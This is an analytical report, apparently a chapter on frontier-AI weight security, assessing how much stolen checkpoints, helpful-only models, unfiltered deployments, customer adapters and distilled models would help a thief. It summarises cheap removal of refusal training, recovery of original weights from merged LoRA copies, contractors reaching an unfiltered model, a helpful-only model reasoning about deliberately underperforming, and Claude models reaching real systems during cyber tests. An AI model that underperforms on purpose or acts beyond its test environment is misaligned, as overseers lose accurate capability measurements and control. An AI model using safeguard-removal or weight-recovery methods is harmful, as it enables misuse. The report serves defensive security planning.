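*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) tested successive Olmo checkpoints on 7,000 practical tasks, such as selling a share in an apartment or making glazed nuts. The model writes out the steps, and a second model judges whether they contain a critical failure, meaning a mistake that would prevent success. The score is the percentage of tasks without one. The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 80.5% of a sample of 200 answers. The tasks are harmless, but a novice trying to make a weapon would also want correct step-by-step instructions from a model.

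| Checkpoint | Olmo 2, 7 billion | Olmo 2, 32 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 10.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Finished base model | 22.3 | 35.5 | 24.9 |
| After post-training | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.2 |

Scores taken before post-training understate the difference between stealing an early checkpoint and stealing a late one. After a tenth of its pretraining, Olmo 3 already had about three-quarters of the score it would have at the end of pretraining, but a thief would train the checkpoint further before using it. A second experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer to this case. They applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Olmo 3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning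 added 3.6 points to the checkpoint at 10% and 20.3 to the one at 100%. If these gains simply add to the scores in the table, the early checkpoint ends up at about 24 and the late one at about 46.

Midtraining produces large gains with little computation. Ettinger and colleagues report that it raised their 32-billion-weight model's score from 48.4 to 69.7 on a set of mathematics tests, with two runs that each used less than 2% as much text as pretraining. Scores on multiple-choice science questions rose only from 72.3 to 75.6. The model evidently had much of its factual knowledge before midtraining, but its ability to work through problems improved sharply. With little additional computation, a thief who had good mathematics and code data could therefore close much of the gap between a pretrained checkpoint and a finished base model.

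Fine-tuning alone can give a base model much of the capability needed for software repair. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that one base model, after supervised fine-tuning, solved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, on the first attempt. A version with extra midtraining started about two percentage points higher and stayed ahead through 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither version improved much during those steps, but according to the paper, 20 steps are too few to measure a gain.

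Ettinger and colleagues also scored their larger reasoning model after each step of post-training. The last column shows the scores for the version with 21 more days of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
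| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The largest change is in the safety score. On science and general knowledge, the fine-tuned checkpoint almost matched the final version, so someone who stole the checkpoint would lose little capability and have less safety training to undo.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

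Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does, and the answer affects how much a stolen base model is worth. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and training algorithms, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, which suggests that training had made good answers more frequent without making new ones possible.

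An invented example shows how the two results fit together. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model averages 99%, while the trained model reaches only 50%.

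The results of Chang and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning draws on what a model learned in pretraining, since it helped the early checkpoint so little. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes this idea further by training OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards. These rewards don't depend on which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the checkpoint already contains.

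*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, claims that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, can teach a model to solve problems its base model cannot. Longer training may matter too. When Ai2 tripled the length of its run, from 750 steps to 2,300, the score on AIME 2025 rose by more than five points and had not levelled off when the computing budget ran out. This does not settle the dispute, because the AIME score is an average over single attempts and would rise whether the model had gained new abilities or only become more reliable on problems its base could already solve.

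If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more frequent, a stolen base model already contains most of the capability. A thief who can check answers quickly and easily may not need to train it. Someone looking for a way into a computer system can generate a hundred attack programs and run them to see which one works. A novice following a laboratory protocol can't do this, because each failed attempt may take weeks and use up materials, so he needs a model that is right the first time. How useful the base model is to him therefore depends on how well someone can post-train it.

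If reinforcement learning does create new abilities, the base model is worth less to a thief and the later checkpoints are worth more. But a thief with the base model could still use distillation, which is cheaper than long reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new patterns of reasoning, and anyone can use a downloadable reasoning model as the teacher. The base model of a dangerous system should therefore stay in the protected set by default, whether or not reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

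### The compute still missing at a checkpoint

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses a standard approximation for the computation in pretraining:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. If a thief takes a checkpoint after a fraction *f* of pretraining, the missing computation is (1 − f) · C.

For a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text, C is 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about the speed that Ettinger and colleagues achieved, and rents for $2 an hour. After a checkpoint saved 40% of the way through pretraining, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations remain, which take 25 million chip-hours.

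| Pretraining completed | Operations missing | Cost to finish pretraining | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | $83 million | 174 days |
| 10% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | $75 million | 156 days |
| 40% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 104 days |
| 95% | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | $4 million | 9 days |

If post-training costs as much relative to pretraining as it did for Olmo 3, it adds about $16 million to every row. A thief starting from scratch would need $99 million. Stealing the 10% checkpoint would reduce that to $91 million, so it would make a difference only to groups with between $91 million and $99 million to spend. Stealing the 95% checkpoint would help anyone with more than $20 million. Stealing the early checkpoint saves no money if a downloadable base model is already as good.

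These sums can overstate the completion cost, because the thief only needs a model that reaches the capability threshold T, which may not require finishing the developer's training plan. He could stop pretraining at 40% and go straight to midtraining. In the example, midtraining on 400 billion tokens would cost under $2 million, compared with $50 million for the rest of pretraining. The resulting model would be worse than the finished one but might still reach T. For a safety case, the missing computation gives a useful first estimate of the completion cost, but the developer then has to test the shortcuts.

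### Which checkpoints a safety case can leave out

To exclude early checkpoints, the developer needs an inability argument that also covers the models a thief could train from them. The developer can have a team finish training checkpoints from across the run on the thief's budget, using the best training methods the thief could plausibly obtain and skipping training stages where that helps.

Suppose T is 70 on the scale used earlier, where public resources alone reach 40. The completed checkpoints might score 44 at 10% of pretraining, 61 at 50%, 68 at 75% and 74 at 90%. With a safety margin of five points, the developer could exclude every checkpoint up to 50%. It would have to protect the 75% checkpoint and all later ones, as well as any untested ones between 50% and 75%.

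This reasoning infers the capabilities of untested checkpoints from those of tested ones, which is safe only if capability rises fairly smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar assumption, that general capabilities do not jump far when computing power and research effort grow gradually. The Olmo results mostly fit this within pretraining, though with some noise. For example, the larger Olmo 2 model scored 12.3 on the practical tasks at 10% of pretraining and 10.9 at 20%. The assumption fails when the training data change. Midtraining raised the smaller Olmo 2 model's mathematics score from 12.7 to 41.7 with less than 4% more text. The developer should therefore test before and after every such change, and more densely where the relevant skill tends to appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from roughly the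 first trillion tokens of each model's training, because its authors expected most simple skills to emerge in that period.

Early checkpoints can also be deleted. A developer needs only the most recent ones to recover from a crash, and if it keeps the rest for research, it can weigh that use against the effort of testing and guarding them.

This method cannot exclude the last checkpoints before release. Completing their training takes little or no computing power, and they already score close to the released model, with some scoring higher on particular skills. In the Olmo 3 results, the checkpoint after preference training recalled facts better than either final version, and the 32-billion-weight base model's mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during training on long documents. An earlier checkpoint could likewise be better than the released model at the skill that defines T. Late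 checkpoints can also be more dangerous together than separately. When Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights from two midtraining runs, the resulting model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the two it was made from. A thief with two checkpoints just below the threshold could try the same thing with almost no computing power.

The developer has to start protecting checkpoints before the tests are finished. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, a run that saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would save one every 75 minutes or slightly less. If completing and testing a stolen checkpoint took nine days, as Olmo 3's post-training did, the run would have saved well over 150 newer ones before the result was known. The developer therefore has to forecast when the run will first produce a checkpoint that passes the test, and have the stronger security in place by then.

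## Helpful-only models and models run without safeguards

A helpful-only model is roughly as capable as the finished product, and it will answer questions about poisons or write attack code. It is not for sale, and it may begin as a test tool that few people outside the company have heard of.

### How developers make and use them

To make a helpful-only model, a developer can post-train a base model on helpful answers and leave out examples of refusals. It can also take a model that already refuses and train it to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes helpful-only variants as having their "behavioral harmlessness safeguards trained away", which suggests the second method. A thief with the released weights would have to do the same training, so a developer that has made a helpful-only model this way has good evidence of the resources required.

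Developers need these models mainly to measure what a model can do. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer, so a low score could be mistaken for a lack of ability. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an early helpful-only snapshot in expert red-teaming, automated tests on known biological weapons and two trials with human participants. In one trial, five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. In the other, seven chemists worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help, and three did so with only the internet. Anthropic ran the final Mythos 5 on tasks that do not provoke refusals, such as designing RNA sequences. It did not compare the two versions directly, but expects their dangerous abilities to be similar.

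Some reluctance can remain after retraining. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read those with high scores. In two, the helpful-only model's written reasoning included an intention not to try too hard to evade the screening of DNA orders. In six others, it considered refusing and then did the task. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its results, but the helpful-only score is still a lower bound on the model's capability.

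Helpful-only models also make it easier to test filters. If a harmful request gets no useful answer from a model that refuses, the tester cannot easily tell whether the filter or the refusal training was responsible. With a helpful-only model behind the filter, any harmful answer that gets through is a failure of the filter. The developer can also use the helpful-only model to write the examples of harmful content needed to train the filter, since a model that refuses is a poor source of them.

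Anthropic also uses helpful-only models to look for misbehaviour in other models. A helpful-only version of the older Claude Opus 4.8 conducted and scored about 1,450 automated investigations on each of two versions of Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 was already on sale by then. A helpful-only model can therefore remain in regular use as a research tool long after the tests it was made for, and a developer should not assume that someone deleted it at release.

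Anthropic also has external evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Its outside red-teamers for Mythos 5 included a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. This testing requires only a connection to the model, so evaluators can use a helpful-only model without holding a copy of it.

### One set of weights under two names

A helpful-only model has different weights from the released model. A company can also run the released weights with fewer filters. People describe both as models "without safeguards", but a thief who steals the weights gets a helpful-only model in the first case and the released model in the second.

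Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their filters. According to the system card, Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Fable 5 is on general sale, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on frontier AI development. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards and is available only to vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement.

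| | Filters on | Some or all filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with refusal training | Fable 5, on general sale | Mythos 5, for vetted partners |
| Helpful-only weights | Tests of the filters alone | Red-teaming and trials of dangerous abilities |

Anyone who copied the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. The files in the bottom row differ because further training has changed them.

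Cybersecurity evaluations usually belong in the top right of the table. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard to run models in such tests without the cyber safeguards that the released versions have.

An inventory organised by product could be badly misleading. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits. A security team that rated the Fable 5 weights by Fable 5's test results would give them the protection suited to a weaker model. Organising by product could also obscure the fact that some answers Fable 5's customers receive come from the weights of Opus 4.8.

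A product name is therefore not enough to identify which weights file a product uses or what the model can do. A better inventory has one entry for each distinct set of weights and lists every product, test and internal tool that runs on those weights. The developer then rates each entry by what the model can do with all filters off.

For Fable 5, that rating is high. Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged, less confidently than for earlier models, that the model falls below its threshold for novel weapons, but it still expects that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It also acknowledges that a determined and highly capable state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to those biological abilities, for example by stealing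 the weights, though it does not think such states currently prioritize this.

### How much more a thief gains from the helpful-only version

Write W for the released weights, H for a helpful-only version with the same abilities, and *r* for the cost of training the refusals out of W. A thief with W can always do that training and end up with the equivalent of H, so the completion costs satisfy

κ(W) ≤ κ(H) + r.

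If *r* is small, the two thefts are almost equally serious.

Evidence from open-weight models suggests that removing a model's safeguards takes little work. One example is the few minutes of work that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning and data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. One supervised fine-tuning run for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, which taught a base model to follow instructions and reason, cost about $18,000 in computing. That figure is a rough ceiling, because removing a single behavior from a finished model of that size should cost far less.

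A thief who removed a model's refusals would probably not lose much of its ability either. In August 2025, while preparing to release its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Refusals fell almost to zero with little damage to general ability. After the further training, the model was still behind o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High threshold in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models.

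OpenAI's staff had more skill and computing power than most thieves would, so the study comes close to a worst case for gpt-oss. Retraining the model produced no severe danger because it started well below the threshold, so the result is not reassuring about stronger models. If a closed model is already above the threshold, its developer should expect a thief to recover most of the dangerous ability.

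Suppose that running a stolen model costs $50,000 and removing its refusals costs another $1,000. Among groups that do all the work themselves, H is then useful to anyone with $50,000 and W to anyone with $51,000, so stealing H instead of W makes a model useful to very few additional people. The difference matters somewhat more for people who can run a model but not train one, because they could misuse a leaked copy of H from the first day. If W leaked instead, they would have to wait for someone else to remove its refusals and share the result, which might take days.

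Either approach could give a thief the better model. An amateur who removes a model's refusals might damage the model or leave some refusals in place, and a thief avoids this risk by taking the developer's helpful-only version. But the developer may have made that version from an early snapshot, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, so the final model may be a little better.

A helpful-only model therefore needs at least as much security as the released weights. Protecting it less because it is only a research copy would give thieves a second way to get the same capability. Much stronger security would add less benefit, because a thief could instead steal the released weights and remove their safeguards.

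Deleting the helpful-only version is often better still. If a thief could remove refusals with little effort, so could the developer, who can therefore delete this version after each round of tests and make a new one when needed. The developer would have to repeat some quality checks, and researchers who use a particular version for measurements might object, since a replacement would not behave identically.

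### When the released model lacks the knowledge

The two versions are close in value because refusal training changes a model's behavior but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that removing it afterwards is difficult. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the text before pretraining, the model never learns it, and a thief has to supply it.

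The best-known test of the idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and others, who trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such material, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially, more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues estimate that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

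A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit for a safety case, because a thief who has the right documents can get part of the benefit without retraining the model. The study's models were also small, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

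The attack also used little computing. By the approximation used for checkpoints, fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, that is nine chip-hours, or less than $20. For the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, the same amount of text would take 625 chip-hours and cost about $1,250. These estimates exclude data, staff and failed attempts, and they are for the largest attack in the study, not the amount of fine-tuning needed to defeat the protection. Because the computing costs so little, a developer should test its own filtered model against far larger budgets before it claims that a thief could not restore the missing skill. The thief's main obstacle would be finding suitable text and people able to judge it.

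According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the filter may partly explain why results differ between studies. Removing material on whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce lasting gaps, while removing niche topics or examples of toxic behaviour does not. They caution that developers disclose too little about how much they filtered to allow precise comparisons. They also leave open whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attack and defence require overlapping knowledge. O'Brien and Casper co-wrote both the review and the most favourable study, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

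A company that filters a whole field out of its training data makes a worse product for people who work in that field. It may then train an unfiltered version for vetted biologists, or to measure the effect of the filtering. The table shows how this changes what a thief gains from each theft. The scores are invented and again rate dangerous skill out of 100, with a threshold of 70.

| Stolen copy | Score as stolen | Score after training within the thief's budget |
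|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model with refusals | 15 | 79 |
| Unfiltered model, helpful-only | 80 | 81 |
| Filtered model with refusals | 15 | 52 |
| Filtered model, helpful-only | 45 | 52 |

The capability test uses the last column, where refusal training makes a difference of two points and filtering makes a difference of almost 30. The developer could make an inability argument for both filtered versions and leave them out of the protected set, at least for this threshold. Both unfiltered versions belong in the set, even if the developer never sells them. It would be a mistake to protect the best-selling model most strongly and keep the unfiltered one on a research cluster with weaker controls.

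Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lack this advantage. They share weights, so the biological knowledge available to vetted partners is also in the public model's weights. Splitting them into a filtered and an unfiltered model would make theft of the public one less serious, but could require a second pretraining run, which would cost $83 million for the hypothetical model. The developer could save money by training one filtered model and then adding the missing biological knowledge to a copy. But the easier that is, the less protection filtering gives, because a thief with similar data could do the same.

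That makes the discarded documents valuable. A developer that filters its training text and saves what it removes has a ready-made collection of dangerous material. The collection might raise the filtered model's score in the table from 52 to 74. The filtered weights and the collection would then form a minimal sufficient set, and the inventory would need to include both unless the developer deleted the documents.

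Some researchers try to make a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning by changing how they train it. If the developer adds this resistance in a final stage of training, the checkpoint saved just before that stage has the dangerous knowledge and none of the resistance, so a thief would prefer it to the released model. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because every checkpoint from the run lacks the filtered material. The safety case can rely on resistance training only if it also accounts for the checkpoints saved before it.

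### Losing the safeguards while keeping the weights

A person who only wants unfiltered answers can look for a connection that bypasses the filters instead of stealing a copy of the model. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed two failures at the company that show how this can happen, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details.

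In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological material. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks.

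Outsiders also got into Mythos that month with a contractor's credentials. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The two accounts may concern the same episode, but the reported methods differ.

The other failure was larger and involved no intrusion. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging of flagged messages, so no reviewer received a warning. The Next Web reports that many of the companies supplying the contractors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of weapon-maker.

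Anthropic later had a model search every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It also believes there may be similar gaps it has not found, which is a fair inference given how long this one lasted.

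The main difference between unfiltered access and theft is that the developer can end access. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a novice needs 300 answers and gets ten a day. At that rate, two weeks of unfiltered access would yield 140 answers and eleven months more than 3,000. These figures are hypothetical, and someone who expected to be cut off would ask faster. Because the harm depends on how long access lasts, a claim about unfiltered access needs a detection time. A claim about stolen weights does not, because the thief already has a permanent copy by the time the developer finds out.

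Whether a model is helpful-only matters more when someone has only an API key than when someone steals the weights, because a user with only an API key cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. The Next Web's account does not describe the contractors' Mythos Preview as helpful-only, so its trained refusals were presumably still in place. With a helpful-only model, a user would have faced neither refusals nor biological filters. A developer can reasonably protect both models' weights equally and still set much stricter rules for who may send requests to the helpful-only model.

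Controls on copying weights do little about any of this. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, which makes theft harder, but the contractors never needed such an account. Anthropic is separately building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents (models that act on their own over many steps) with weaker protections than intended.

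When the filters are off, the risk may come from the model itself as well as from its users. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, being evaluated without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the tests, check the isolation before each evaluation and monitor the model as it works. A safety case for a closed model therefore has to state who can run the weights with the filters off, on which systems, and how quickly the developer would notice anyone else doing so.

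## Customer fine-tunes, adapters and smaller models trained from the original

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples of requests and good answers, the provider uses them to train the model on its own machines, and the customer gets a new model name to use in its requests. The customer never receives the weights, but each job gives the provider new weights to store.

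### What hosted fine-tuning leaves in storage

The provider can keep a full set of changed weights, or it can keep an adapter and load it beside the original. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Bedrock service trains a separate copy of the original model for each customer. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon also stores and manages the result. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a lighter approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is a common way to make an adapter.

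LoRA leaves each matrix of original weights, W, as it is and trains two narrow matrices, B and A. The changed weights are

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product BA is as large as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of the 16 rows of A, so it can represent only a limited range of changes. Microsoft says this simplification does not significantly affect performance.

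At that ratio, an adapter for the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights would take up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 1,000 gigabytes for the model itself. A provider with a thousand customers could store 4 terabytes of adapters and one original, instead of 1,000 terabytes of full copies. Using adapters also requires fewer chips, because one loaded original can serve many customers. But a separate adapter adds a little computation to every request. Engineers can avoid this by adding BA to W once and saving the result, which makes sense for a customer who sends many requests. The merged copy is another complete model.

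The models that customers can fine-tune are often older or smaller than the flagships. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complains that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini can be fine-tuned. Many customer fine-tunes today are therefore probably well below any dangerous threshold. The developer can leave these out of the protected set once it has tested the original model with some allowance for further training.

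Fine-tuned models can outlast the service that made them. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped new customers from creating fine-tuned models, and existing customers lose the option in January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the original models. Even then, "shutdown" means only that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, and some customers may be able to pay for continued access. An inventory should therefore record when the weights were deleted, which can't be inferred from the date a product closed.

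### What an adapter or a merged copy gives a thief

An adapter has no general ability on its own, and its matrices will not fit a model with a different architecture. A merged copy keeps all the original's abilities, except any that fine-tuning damaged, and adds what the customer taught it. A merged copy of a dangerous model therefore needs at least as much protection as the released weights, even if the customer uses it only to sort insurance claims. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals, sometimes by accident, which makes a stolen copy easier to misuse.

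Adapters are harder to classify because their value depends on what else the thief has. In the earlier invented inventory, a biology customer's adapter raised the stolen weights' score from 65 to 78 on a scale where 70 is dangerous. An adapter for an open-weight model could be a greater risk. Suppose a provider also hosts open models, and a vaccine company pays it to fine-tune one that scores 62. If the adapter raises the score to 73, it passes the capability test by itself, because anyone can download the base model. It would fail only if the thief could have trained an equally good adapter from public data within his budget. Specialist data is scarce, so the developer should start with adapters trained on unpublished laboratory results or on collections of working attack code.

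An adapter may remain useful after the developer updates the model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes ParamΔ, a technique by Cao and colleagues that takes the difference between a base model's weights and those of its instruction-trained version and adds it to a newer base model. That work used changes to the full weights, but a low-rank adapter also represents a change to the weights. Adapters made for a retired model may therefore still pose a risk.

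### Recovering the original from several merged copies

A single merged copy does not show which part of each weight came from the original model and which from the adapter, but several copies together can. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed this for an attacker who has the weights of several models, each made by merging a LoRA adapter into the same original, but has neither the original nor any of the separate adapters.

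Recovery is possible because every copy contains the same W and differs from it only by a low-rank change. Subtracting one copy from another cancels W and leaves the difference between their two changes, which is not enough to determine either change. The correct W must leave a low-rank remainder when subtracted from every copy, so more copies rule out more candidates until the answer is nearly unique.

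The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the original weights, averaged over layers. A lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Copies used | Error of a fine-tuned copy | Error of the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, which classifies images | 5 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images | 5 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
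| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B after preference training | 8 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

An error of −16 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.00000001 per weight, so for practical purposes the recovery was exact. Images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009 on a scale of visual difference, compared with 0.514 for images from the fine-tuned copies. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public website, while Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral ones themselves on overlapping parts of the same datasets. Recovering Mistral's weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and required no training data.

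Higher ranks make recovery harder. In one set of runs on the image classifier, the error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, which is hardly better than using a fine-tuned copy unchanged. Horwitz and colleagues did not extend the work to models whose weights had all changed freely, which they call probably the hardest case. Copies stored with fewer bits per weight should also be harder to use, because rounding disturbs every weight.

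Two years later, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, still use the method as the standard attack, calling it the state of the art in weight recovery. They test a defence for models that run on customers' own devices. It moves the most important low-rank part of the model into the authorised adapters, so the model produces nonsense without one. The recovery attack failed against Stable Diffusion protected in this way, however many adapters the attacker collected. Ordinary fine-tuning was more successful. The protection cut a score for how well images match their captions from 0.267 to 0.118, and training on 100,000 samples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance, without a formal guarantee. Another follow-up, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), found that the adapters of image models can reveal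 how many examples their owner trained on, so an adapter can also leak information about a customer.

A provider that merges many customers' adapters into separate copies of one closed model closely fits the assumptions of Horwitz and colleagues. But the first merged copy gives a thief most of what he wants, and further copies add less than the research might suggest. Combining them recovers what the copies have in common. Because customers start from the released model, the thief would recover that model, including its refusals, and could not work back to the base model behind it.

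Recovering the original model from merged copies matters more when the original is more capable than any of the copies. If fine-tuning for customer service has made a model worse at chemistry, a thief with a dozen such copies could recover the original's ability. Some developers might also use low-rank changes to make a model forget dangerous material, and give each partner a copy with a different change. Those copies would all be built on the same unmodified model, so someone who collected enough of them could recover the forgotten material. Deleting the original also achieves little while merged copies of it survive. A safety case should therefore treat every merged copy of a dangerous model as a full copy of the original, even if fine-tuning seems to have removed some of its abilities.

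### Distilled and draft models

Developers also use distillation to train smaller models from their large ones. The large "teacher" model answers many prompts, and the smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A student runs without its teacher, so a thief gets a working model in a smaller file that needs fewer chips. The student is usually weaker than its teacher, and the developer has to measure by how much.

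The subject of the training answers may be a poor guide to what a distilled model can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model acquiring general reasoning, which improves its performance on nearly every task. The company gives no scores or model sizes, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect is. But the finding is reason enough to test every distilled model, even one meant only to write code, against every threshold in the safety case.

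A draft model is a small model that speeds up a large one. It guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass, keeps the correct ones and replaces the first mistake. If the draft model guesses *k* tokens and each has a chance *a* of being right, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses and an 80% chance for each, that is 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The easy words account for much of this success, and the large model supplies the rest. A thief with only the draft model has a small, weak language model, or nothing usable if the developer built it as an attachment to the large one. A thief who also has the large model saves on hardware, but he could train a draft model himself. Under the capability test, a draft model belongs in the protected set only if the cost of running the stolen weights is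 what keeps the thief from reaching the threshold.

### Reward models and safety classifiers

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores in reinforcement learning to reinforce good answers when no automatic check exists. The developer may have built the reward model from a full copy of the large model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a score. The file would then contain nearly all the large model's weights, and a thief could use it as a late checkpoint of that model. Testing the reward model's outputs would reveal no dangerous ability, because it produces only scores.

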